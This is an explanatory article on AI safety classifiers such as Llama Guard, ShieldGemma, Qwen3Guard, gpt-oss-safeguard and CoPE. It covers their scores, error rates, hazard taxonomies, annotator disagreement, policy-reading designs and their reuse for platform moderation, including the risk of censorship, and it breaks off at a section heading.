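# AI Safety Classifiers in Platform Moderation: Reuse, Control of the Criteria and Accountability

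## What safety classifiers do and why one tool serves two purposes

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a piece of text, or sometimes an image, as allowed or not allowed under a set of rules. AI companies build these models to screen what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots reply. Social networks, online games and messaging services have a similar problem with what their users write to one another. Deciding whether to remove, restrict, label or leave up that material is called platform moderation. Both jobs involve applying rules to text, so a classifier built for one can usually be used for the other, though it may not do the second job as well.

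OpenAI's guide to its moderation models gives the phrase "how to shoplift" as an example for the category "illicit", which covers advice or instruction on committing illicit acts. If somebody asks a chatbot "How do you shoplift?" and the classifier marks the question as a violation, the company can withhold the answer, pass the exchange to a human reviewer or, if the account keeps sending similar messages, act against the account. Usually, one person goes without one answer. If a shop assistant posts the same question on a forum for retail staff to learn which tricks to watch for, the classifier gives the same verdict because the text is the same. But the forum can then take down the post, which also removes it for everybody who might have read it or replied.

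The category also suits the chatbot better than the forum, because a chatbot may well answer a request with instructions, whereas a question on a forum instructs nobody until someone answers it. OpenAI's guide tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. The organisation that builds the classifier (the supplier) therefore shapes the scores, and the organisation that runs the platform (the operator) decides how they affect users.

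### Refusal training and separate classifiers

A chatbot can also refuse a request without a classifier. In refusal training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it declines such requests by itself. This changes the same numerical weights that produce its ordinary answers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three such training methods on three open models and found that how a model produces refusals internally depends on both the method and the model. Even where a few internal components produce much of the refusal, they operate on that one model's internal states, so a social network cannot take them out and run them on its posts.

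A forum couldn't rely on a chatbot's refusals to find posts that break its rules, because a refusal reflects whether the chatbot should help with a request. Someone who posts "my neighbour is an idiot" isn't requesting help, and a chatbot will probably reply with sympathy whatever the forum's rule on insults.

A safety classifier is separate from the chatbot. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes this kind of model as a filter around the main one that screens inputs, outputs or both, and lists easy updating and modularity among its advantages. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses the common name "guardrail models" for classifiers that check prompts and responses against a safety policy. Because a classifier only needs text and returns a label or a number, any service that has text can use one.

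Companies normally use both methods together. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes training the company's models to respond safely and then adding classifiers as a further layer of defence. A classifier can flag a response even when the model has behaved as trained. If a chatbot declines to explain how to build a weapon, for example, the refusal itself can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, according to OpenAI's guide.

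### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers return a number, either alongside a yes or no or instead of one. OpenAI's moderation service gives each category a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs there. Meta's Llama Guard, released for screening chatbot conversations, produces the word "safe" or "unsafe", and Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) take the score from the probability the model gives to that first word. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a more recent model that takes a safety question in plain language along with the content and returns one continuous score. To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which content is flagged.

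Four things can then happen to a post. The counts below are for an imaginary day when users write 10,000 posts, 100 of which break a rule.

| | Breaks the rule | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,860 | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 40 allowed posts that the classifier flagged are false positives, and a classifier that produces many of them is over-flagging. The 20 violations it let through are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rule, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier flagged, 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

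F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table this comes to 73%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a good F1. For example, flagging all 10,000 posts would give a recall of 100%, a precision of 1% and an F1 of about 2%. Raising the threshold generally increases precision and lowers recall, so the classifier flags fewer innocent posts but misses more violations.

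A classifier's F1 score combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show whether the classifier mostly misses harmful content or mostly flags harmless content. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tested several rivals of their own moderation model on hate speech. A version of Llama Guard reached 88% precision and 64% recall, for an F1 of 74%. Google's ShieldGemma had 68% precision and 98% recall, for an F1 of 80%. Llama Guard missed more than a third of the hate speech, while nearly a third of what ShieldGemma flagged was not hate speech. An operator's choice between them therefore affects who is harmed. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, links false positives to over-moderation, which silences legitimate speech, and false negatives to under-moderation, which leaves people exposed to abuse.

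Accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is of little use here. The classifier in the table scores 99.4%, but one that never flagged anything would score 99.0%. Violations can be far rarer in practice than in the table. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's first moderation service, reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%.

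Precision also depends on how common violations are, so it can change when a classifier moves from one service to another. The classifier in the table catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 40 in every 9,900 allowed posts. If violations made up 0.04% of traffic, a million posts would contain 400 violations. The same classifier would catch 320 of them and wrongly flag about 4,040 allowed posts, so its precision would fall from 67% to roughly 7%. A precision figure measured on chatbot prompts is therefore a poor guide to precision on a forum, unless violations are about as common in both places and the classifier handles both kinds of text equally well.

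What a score means depends on the tool's criteria, that is, whatever determines which content counts as a violation. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) compares Llama Guard with Perspective API, an older service for rating comments, and includes a machine-written text about buying marijuana seeds. Llama Guard gave the text 0.93 and Perspective gave it 0.08. Both scores are reasonable, because Llama Guard has a category for controlled substances and Perspective rates how rude a text is.

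### Borrowing in both directions

Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched the first of these classifiers, Perspective, in 2017 to help publishers deal with abusive comments. It defined toxicity as rudeness likely to drive people out of a conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) then used Perspective to score text written by language models. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, they split sentences from the web in half, had models continue the first halves, and counted any continuation that scored above 0.5 as toxic. Because Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, they also checked its scores against their own judgement. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 texts written by people and 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2, an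 early OpenAI language model. The correlation between their ratings and Perspective's scores fell from 0.83 on the human texts to 0.65 on the GPT-2 texts. With samples this small, the gap in agreement could be due to chance, but the fall in correlation is less likely to be.

The practice spread anyway. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models, 29 to filter the text that such models learn from, and 50 to study human discussion. They also dispute Gehman and colleagues' reading of its score as a probability, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic, unlike real comment sections. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and cites lower demand for a standalone tool.

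Reuse in the other direction began with classifiers that AI companies made for their own products. OpenAI trained its 2022 moderation model partly on prompts that customers had sent to its language models. Markov and colleagues had found that models trained on public text from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter did badly on OpenAI's traffic, where texts were usually much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced that the service was free for content generated through OpenAI's own interface and excluded third-party traffic. The exclusion may not have been strict even then, since Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases New & Improved GPT-Based Moderation Tools* mentions a restricted trial for other traffic. OpenAI had dropped the restriction by 2024, when its *Upgrading the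 Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* listed social media platforms among the service's users and offered it free to all developers.

Meta built Llama Guard because it found existing moderation tools a poor fit for chatbots. Inan and colleagues call reusing tools like Perspective a reasonable starting point, but object that none of them separates the risk in a user's message from the risk in the chatbot's reply. In their example, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot gives an unsafe answer, suggesting that the user steal one from a zoo. They scored each tool on ToxicChat, a collection of real questions to a chatbot, by the area under its precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.626, OpenAI's service 0.588 and Perspective 0.532. None of the three had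 been trained on ToxicChat, so it is a fairer comparison than Meta's own test set, where Llama Guard led by much more.

Inan and colleagues give three reasons why moderating chatbots differs from moderating people: human and machine text differ in style and length, human posts mostly raise problems of hate speech, and chatbot conversations come as pairs of prompt and response. The second reason understates the range of problems on platforms, which also deal with drug sales, threats and sexual content. The other two are convincing, and they also suggest that a tool made for chatbots may work badly on comments. Chakrabarti and colleagues warn of this problem with Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

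OpenAI has since moved towards tools designed for both settings. *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed that platforms give their written rules to a general chatbot model and have it label posts, using the chatbot as a classifier. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it) that takes a written policy along with the content to judge. The examples in OpenAI's announcement include a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, and early testers included the chat service Discord. The model's description page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists both filtering language-model inputs and outputs and labelling online content as intended uses.

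### What "dual use" means

Safety classifiers sort very large amounts of text by a criterion. They can be used for protection, ordinary rule enforcement or censorship, depending on the criterion and on what the operator does with the result. This is a different sense of "dual use" from the one in export control, where the term describes goods with both civilian and military applications.

A model like gpt-oss-safeguard could serve all of these uses. OpenAI has published policies for it aimed at protecting teenagers from harms such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, and suggests using them to filter content in real time and to analyse what users have posted. A review site could use the model to enforce an ordinary rule against fake reviews. A government could also write a policy against criticism of its leaders, and posts would be scored and removed in the same way.

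Chakrabarti and colleagues, who released their own policy-reading model openly, argue that small communities on Reddit, Bluesky or Discord lack the resources for sophisticated moderation at scale, and that an adaptable model lets them set their own standards instead of adopting those of a large platform. They also acknowledge that authoritarian governments already filter speech with machine learning and that a cheaper, more accurate model could make such filtering more effective. Their tests measure labelling accuracy and do not address the empirical question of how much an open release adds to what those governments already have.

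Whether a more accurate classifier helps or harms people depends on the rule it enforces. Higher recall means that fewer people come across instructions for self-harm if the rule forbids them, but it also means that more critics are silenced if the rule forbids criticising the president, in which case an F1 of 100% would be the worst result. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest licence terms that prohibit mass surveillance, but concede that such terms are hard to enforce.

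## Fixed-category classifiers: how the criteria get into the model

A fixed-category classifier learns its criteria in training, and changing them fully requires training it again. A company first writes a policy that lists and defines the kinds of content it wants to catch. Annotators then label example texts according to the policy. Finally, the company trains a model on the labelled texts, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

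The policy guides the annotators, but the model learns from their labels. Suppose a policy forbids insults, but annotators regularly label "you clown" as acceptable because they find it too mild. The model will learn to allow the phrase. If the company later rewrites its definition of an insult, the model will keep allowing the phrase until someone relabels the examples and retrains the model.

### OpenAI's 2022 moderation model

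The policy behind the moderation model that OpenAI described in 2022 had five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Markov and colleagues divided three of these by severity. For hateful content, the most severe grade covers threats and calls for violence, and the grade below it covers derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements. The policy allows neutral mentions of a group and quoting hate speech to comment on it. The model returns eight scores, one for each main category and one each for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

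The model's only input is the text to be judged. A neural network processes the text, and eight small output networks each turn the result into one score. Because the model cannot take a policy as input, everything it has learned about the difference between quoting hate speech and endorsing it comes from labelled examples.

Useful examples were hard to find because violations were rare in OpenAI's traffic. The team used active learning, a method in which the current model helps to choose what people label next. They scored a large random sample of customer traffic, then picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way contained a violation, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen purely at random. For hateful threats, active learning raised the share from 0.03% to 0.67%. A drawback is that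 if the current model gives low scores to a kind of violation, annotators will see it mostly in the randomly chosen texts.

Annotators hired through outside vendors labelled the data. OpenAI held regular sessions with them on borderline texts, including those where they disagreed with its own auditors, and then made the instructions more precise. For each category, the auditors checked 10 texts that annotators had marked as violations and 10 that the model had scored above 50%. The team treated the auditors' labels as correct, so OpenAI's reading of the policy prevailed over the annotators' when the two differed. The team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half to score the other, and flagged texts where the model's prediction differed from the label. If an audit showed that more than 30% of a flagged sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled the whole flagged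 set.

A model can also learn criteria that nobody intended. An early version of one classifier gave the input "black women." a high score for hate. In a public dataset its developers examined, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were violations, which probably explains why a model trained on it could treat the phrase itself as hateful. The developers added 69,000 artificial examples that paired negative sentences about people with the same sentences about objects, such as a black blanket. The area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, but the word "gay" could still raise a hate score.

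Results on other organisations' data also show how closely a model follows its labels. Jigsaw's Perspective beat OpenAI's model on four of the five labels in a Jigsaw test set, including insults and threats. OpenAI's model won on OpenAI's test set in every category where a comparison was possible. Some of the compared categories match only roughly because the two companies define them differently.

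### Llama Guard: categories in the prompt

Meta's Llama Guard does receive a policy, though a short one. Inan and colleagues built it from the general language model Llama 2 and gave it an instruction with four parts: the task (check the user's messages or the chatbot's), a numbered list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the format of the answer. If the model answers "unsafe", it also lists the numbers of the violated categories.

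The first version had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta's researchers called this a sample taxonomy and wrote it because no standard one existed.

Meta built Llama Guard's training data from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to study harmlessness. It kept the opening message of each conversation and had an internal Llama model write new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, staff who normally probe models for harmful behaviour, then labelled 13,997 pairs of prompt and response. Criminal planning accounts for 3,915 of the prompts and self-harm for only 89. Meta held back a quarter of the data for testing, so Llama Guard had about 67 self-harm prompts to learn from, plus a similar number of responses and whatever Llama 2 had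 already learned. The data consists of exchanges between a person and a chatbot, not posts from one person to others.

The researchers also wanted an operator to be able to switch a category off by deleting it from the list. In some training examples, they deleted categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they deleted every category the text violated and changed the label to "safe". This trains the model to use the list, but every list in these examples is a subset of the same six categories.

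Llama Guard's score comes from the first token of its answer (a token is a word or word fragment). A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number, z, and converts these numbers into probabilities. The score is the probability of "unsafe":

score = exp(z_unsafe) / Σ exp(z_v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

If "unsafe" gets 2, "safe" gets 0 and all other tokens get very low numbers, the score is about 0.88. Code in a *Tutorial* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, computes the score for Llama Guard 3 in this way. Google's ShieldGemma asks a yes-or-no question instead and compares only the tokens "Yes" and "No". *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives the formula

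score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

where LL is the logarithm of a token's probability. Raising T or α moves the score towards 0.5, so the model appears less certain. With the values Google used in its tests, T = 1 and α = 0, the score is simply the share of "Yes" in the two probabilities combined.

Llama Guard's categories are in the prompt, so an operator can rewrite them, but how well this works depends on how close the new categories are to those the model was trained on. On OpenAI's test set, Inan and colleagues measured an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.837 with Llama Guard's own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own model. This was an easy test because the two sets of categories cover much the same harms.

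In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, the developer celmore25 wrote a rule against discussing competitors of the bank JP Morgan. When the user in a test conversation asked about Goldman Sachs, Llama Guard 2 labelled the conversation "safe". Meta reported an "unsafe" score of 0.020. A fuller rule that named Goldman Sachs raised the score to 0.148, and adding a note that the conversation did involve a competitor raised it to 0.202, still well below the usual threshold of 0.5. Meta suggested further training or a different threshold. This is a single example, but Meta acknowledged that the model might generalise poorly to categories unlike those usual in content moderation.

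### Whose judgements the labels record

Categories are chosen before any labelling, and a harm without a category may never get a label. On a test set with 11 categories, the original Llama Guard reached an F1 of 67% and Llama Guard 2 reached 92%, according to Meta's description of Llama Guard 2, reproduced in *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, a repackaged version of the model. Meta attributes the older model's low score to the additional categories, which were not part of its training.

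Definitions also reflect the legal and cultural setting of the people who write them. OpenAI's policy has a grade for depictions of sexual activity that would be illegal in real life, and Markov and colleagues note that this grade most closely followed US law. Much of their data came from a US context, and only about 5% was in a language other than English. They aimed for a widely applicable taxonomy, but advised anyone using it elsewhere to evaluate it first.

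Annotators can read the same definition differently. Markov and colleagues cite research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what counted as hate speech. Companies usually reduce such disagreements to one label per text, often by majority vote.

Google trained ShieldGemma on labels decided by a majority vote of human raters. The model covers six types of harm: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity and profanity. Gemini, Google's general language model, generated most of the candidate texts. Google narrowed these to 15,000, favouring texts that an earlier model had classified with low confidence, and had three people rate each one. It kept 10,500 for training. Gemini generated one text, a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are, under the heading of hate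 speech, but the raters decided whether it was hate speech.

A majority vote among three raters can underrepresent a minority view. Suppose 20% of possible raters consider a phrase hateful. If Google picks three at random, the chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. Over many such votes, the classifier's training labels will therefore mark the phrase as hateful about half as often as individual raters would. Markov and colleagues warn that majority votes can mute the opinions of marginalised groups, including in decisions about posts that concern them. Keeping every rater's label would preserve the disagreement, but the operator would still have to decide which posts to remove.

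### The MLCommons hazard taxonomy

From Llama Guard 2 onwards, Meta replaced its own categories with ones based on a taxonomy from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI systems. The consortium's working group on AI safety drew up the taxonomy for a benchmark, a standard test of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal et al., 2024) explains that a few of the paper's authors did most of the work over ten weeks, with comments from weekly meetings. They interviewed 12 experts from civil society outside the group and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, along with community guidelines from industry. The paper's many authors include staff of Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel as well as academics, so companies that build chatbots helped to define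 what a chatbot should not say.

The taxonomy has 13 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation, and sexual content. To qualify, a hazard had to involve activity widely recognised as illegal, or pose a heightened risk to society or individuals. The group designed the benchmark for one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. Most definitions depend on what the assistant's answer does. For example, an answer may describe a violent crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse one.

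*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents the next version of the taxonomy, which has 12 categories because it treats elections as a kind of specialised advice. Sexual content and specialised advice are now "contextual" hazards, which a company can leave out when they don't matter for its product. Under the instructions, annotators should follow the policy whatever their personal beliefs, treat truly ambiguous content as harmless, and allow a character in a story to say things that the assistant may not say itself. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm.

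Llama Guard 2 uses 11 of the original 13 categories. Meta left out elections and defamation because judging them requires current facts and a way to check whether a statement is true. Meta trained the new model on old Llama Guard data relabelled under the new taxonomy, so it learned different criteria from some of the same conversations. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* lists all 13 categories plus one for the abuse of tools that run code, with a warning that elections and defamation may require up-to-date knowledge. Llama Guard 4, which was released in April 2025 and also accepts images, has the same 14 categories, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*.

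Meta hoped that a shared taxonomy would encourage common standards and make classifiers easier to compare. That is a good reason to adopt one, because a test can rank two classifiers fairly only if both were meant to catch the same things. But classifiers can use the same category name and still apply different criteria. Ghosh and colleagues accept medical, legal or financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer, whereas the category in Llama Guard 3 and 4 covers any response containing such advice. On a tenants' forum, the Llama Guard definition would cover much of the useful content.

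Meta's own wording also varies. The prompt template for Llama Guard 2 in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* counts content that perpetuates negative stereotypes as hate, while the accompanying description of the model mentions only content that demeans or dehumanises people. An operator who reads both cannot tell which definition the annotators followed, and the annotators' reading shaped the model.

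### Qwen3Guard's middle grade

Alibaba's Qwen team gave Qwen3Guard a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) applies it to content whose harmfulness depends on context or may be disputed across applications. An operator can treat this content as unsafe in strict mode or as safe in loose mode. This gives the operator some control over severity, but none over what the categories mean.

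The team trained the model on 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and some generated by language models. For unlabelled texts, several Qwen models voted on the label, with a small set of human labels as a reference. The votes matched human labels with an F1 above 90%. People therefore set the standard on a small sample, and models applied it to a much larger one.

Few of these examples were labelled controversial, so the team devised a way to find more. In early experiments, doubling the proportion of safe examples had made a model more permissive about borderline texts. The team split the training data in half and varied this proportion to train a strict model and a loose model on each half. They then ran each pair of models on the other half and relabelled a text as controversial if the pair disagreed. (The report contradicts itself about the effect of this proportion, since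 it says that more safe examples make a model permissive but also that the strict models had more of them.) Finally, the team used a larger Qwen model to help correct errors in the labels.

The middle grade therefore marks texts on which two models disagreed after training on the same labels in different proportions. It doesn't directly measure disagreement between people or countries. If the original labels consistently marked a phrase as harmless, both models would probably allow it, even if many readers elsewhere found it offensive. The experiment also shows that a company can shift the boundary between allowed and forbidden texts by changing the mix of training examples, even if its written policy stays the same.

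The best mode depends on whose labels the test uses. For user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 83% in loose mode and 69% in strict mode on ToxicChat, the collection of real chatbot questions on which Meta had tested Llama Guard. On Aegis, a safety dataset with different labels, it scored 76% in loose mode and 91% in strict mode. The team's headline average of 90% across seven English test sets uses the better mode for each set, but an operator has to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels. With a single mode, the average is about 86% either way, slightly below the 87% of a rival called PolyGuard.

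Qwen3Guard has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics", which is narrower than its name suggests. It covers the deliberate invention or spread of falsehoods about government actions, history or public figures, if they are "demonstrably untrue" and could deceive the public or harm society. Read literally, the definition excludes true statements and opinions, however critical of a government. Chinese regulation of political content probably explains why the category exists.

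A classifier receives only a text, so it can't check whether a claim is false or whether the author knew it was. Qwen3Guard has to rely on patterns in its training examples, many of which Qwen models labelled. What these models treat as false about a government or a historical event could therefore become part of the criteria. Meta had avoided this problem in Llama Guard 2 by omitting elections and defamation. An operator can't tell from the written definition how Qwen3Guard treats, for example, a post about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and would have to test it on such posts.

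### One post under five taxonomies

Suppose a parent writes "Teachers are vermin" in a local discussion group. The table compares the post with the written definitions. A trained model might classify the post differently if its annotators interpreted the definitions differently.

| Taxonomy | Relevant definition | Does the post break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | Insulting or derogatory content about a group because of its identity | Arguably, since the definition does not limit the groups |
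| Llama Guard, 2023 | Hateful sentiments based on sensitive characteristics such as race or religion | No, since a job is not such a characteristic |
| ShieldGemma, 2024 | Hate on the basis of a protected status, or harassment of an individual | Probably not, unless raters count it as inappropriate language |
| MLCommons, 2025 | Demeaning or dehumanising people because of sensitive characteristics | No, since the definition expressly allows it for a profession |
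| Qwen3Guard, 2025 | "Unethical acts", which include insults and offensive language | Yes, though the grade could be controversial or unsafe |

If the post named a religious group instead of teachers, it would break the rule under all five. They differ on whom a hate rule should protect. MLCommons follows the characteristics that discrimination law commonly protects, and Vidgen and colleagues give teachers, police officers and Republicans as examples of people outside the category. This allows harsh criticism of people in power, but it also means the hate category doesn't protect a teacher when parents abuse the profession. A school that wants to remove such posts would need another category or another tool, while a group that allows parents to vent might find Qwen3Guard too strict.

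### Fixed categories in late 2026

Older classifiers were still used as baselines in October 2026, when *UniGuard* (2026) compared a new model with Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. It described classifiers of this kind as widely used. NVIDIA has added a classifier that covers nine languages and uses 23 categories from the company's own taxonomy, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview*. Google has extended its series to images with *ShieldGemma 2* (2025).

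Newer models often come with a default taxonomy that operators can replace. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) takes its default from S-Eval, an existing safety test, to avoid the biases that writing a new one could introduce. Borrowing makes the criteria easier to compare, but it also brings in any biases of S-Eval's authors. *SingGuard* (June 2026) has a default with 27 categories and more than 80 specific risks, including politically sensitive content. In both models, an operator can narrow the list, extend it or supply new rules while the model is running.

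*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) criticises developers for training and testing classifiers under a single policy, citing Llama Guard as an example. This is a little unfair to Inan and colleagues, who also tested their model with OpenAI's categories, though those were similar to Meta's. A stricter test of whether a model follows new rules would keep the text the same and change the rule so that the correct answer changes too. Meta trained Llama Guard 2 on examples of this kind, using a larger Llama model to rewrite the policy so that a text's label flipped, but Llama Guard 2 still missed the question about Goldman Sachs.

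## Policy-reading classifiers: criteria supplied at the time of use

A policy-reading classifier receives a written policy together with each piece of content and judges the content by that policy. An operator can change the criteria by editing the policy, without labelling new examples or retraining the model. One copy of the model can therefore apply different rules to a school forum and a boxing forum.

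OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of the main terms, criteria for what breaks the rule and what doesn't, and a few examples close to the line. Leaving out the examples, a town's discussion forum might write this policy on harassment:

1. Answer 1 if the post breaks this policy and 0 if it doesn't.
2. An insult is a remark that belittles someone's intelligence, looks or character.
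3. A post breaks this policy if it insults a person whom readers can identify.
4. Exception: users may insult elected officials over how they do their job.

Someone then posts "Councillor Reed is an idiot who can't even get a pothole fixed." The word "idiot" is an insult under clause 2, and clause 3 applies because the post names Reed. But Reed is an elected official and the complaint is about the job, so the exception in clause 4 applies and the correct answer is 0. Suppose the forum's owners then replace clause 4 with "Elected officials have the same protection as everyone else." The correct answer is now 1, although the post and the model haven't changed. OpenAI's 2022 moderation model would give the post the same score both times.

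An operator can ask for just a 0 or 1, for the number of the broken rule, or for a short written reason as well. Some models reason through the policy's clauses in writing before they answer. Others return a label or a probability immediately, which takes less time and computing power.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), and both are versions of general models OpenAI had already released openly. They follow an approach OpenAI first developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company gave that model policies and content to label and rewarded it when its labels matched those of human experts. Because the policy was part of the input, the model could get more rewards by working out how the policy led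 to the label.

OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner so that it can change its policies without retraining a classifier. The company often launches a product under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, this kind of reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models on three tests. In the first, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under every policy. The other two use OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and the chatbot questions in ToxicChat.

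| Model | Correct under all policies | F1, 2022 data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The figures in the first column look low because an answer counts as correct only if the model is right on every policy. If a model is right 95% of the time on each of 15 policies and its mistakes are independent, it will be right on all of them about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). OpenAI does not state how many policies the test included, so 46.3% can't be converted into an accuracy per policy. With 15 policies, the gap between gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and Safety Reasoner would be less than one percentage point per policy. If the mistakes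 cluster on the same difficult texts, accuracy per policy would be lower than this calculation suggests.

Training for policy work helped most in the first test, where the 120b model scored almost 14 points higher than the general model it came from. On the two older datasets, it scored about 3 points higher. These datasets mostly cover familiar harms such as hate and sexual content, which a general model may already classify fairly well.

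OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working from a written policy. An operator with a stable rule and plenty of data may therefore prefer a fixed-category classifier. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens work best. Adding more policies to the same prompt causes "small but meaningful" losses in accuracy, so a platform with 20 policies has to accept those losses or run the model up to 20 times per post.

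### CoPE: one text with opposite labels

If every policy in the training data forbade slurs, a model could get good results by flagging slurs and ignoring the policy. It would then fail when an operator wrote a policy that allowed users to discuss a slur. To avoid this problem, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their model, CoPE, with a method they call contradictory example training. Each example consists of a policy, a text and a label, and the same text appears with opposite labels under different policies.

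For instance, one hate speech policy might forbid even subtle slights against many groups, while another forbids only violent threats against a few. A post with a mild stereotype is labeled 1 under the first policy and 0 under the second. A model has to use the policy text to get both labels right, because a model that ignores it must give the same answer both times and so can't be right more than half the time.

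The team covered seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity, which they defined as incivility towards others in the conversation. For each subject, they wrote a moderate policy and four variants that ranged from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five smaller changes to each version, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. Each of those subjects ended up with 15 to 25 policies, each with its own labels for the same texts.

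The method only works if each policy gives a clear answer. Under a vague rule against "offensive content", a model could again rely on its own sense of what is offensive. The team looked for vague passages with a procedure they call binocular labelling:

1. They wrote a policy and had Claude 3 Opus, a general language model, reword it as heavily as possible without changing its meaning.
2. They had SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, label the same texts under both versions.
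3. They read only the texts on which the two sets of labels differed, and corrected the labels.
4. They rewrote the original policy to remove the ambiguities they had found, and started again.

Chakrabarti and colleagues stopped when SafetyKit's labels under the two wordings of the policy agreed with an F1 above 0.9. A disagreement points to a phrase whose meaning depends on the wording, and people read far fewer texts than they would if they labelled everything by hand. But Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that independent readers apply in the same way, and their stopping rule tests only one tool. If SafetyKit misreads both versions in the same way, the labels match and nobody reviews the text.

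The team also left out policies that require judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended. CoPE was therefore not trained directly on rules such as "no false claims about vaccines" or "no posts meant to humiliate someone".

The result is a model with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, that outputs a single 0 or 1 with no explanation. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested it on texts and policies kept out of training. On their own test sets, it reached an F1 between 88% and 91% for hate speech, toxicity, sexual content and self-harm, but only 73% for harassment. They don't know whether harassment is harder to judge or their data was inconsistent. The held-out policies were variants from the same families as the training policies, so these results are better evidence of how the model handles a new level of strictness than of how it handles an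 entirely new subject.

### Verdicts without written reasoning

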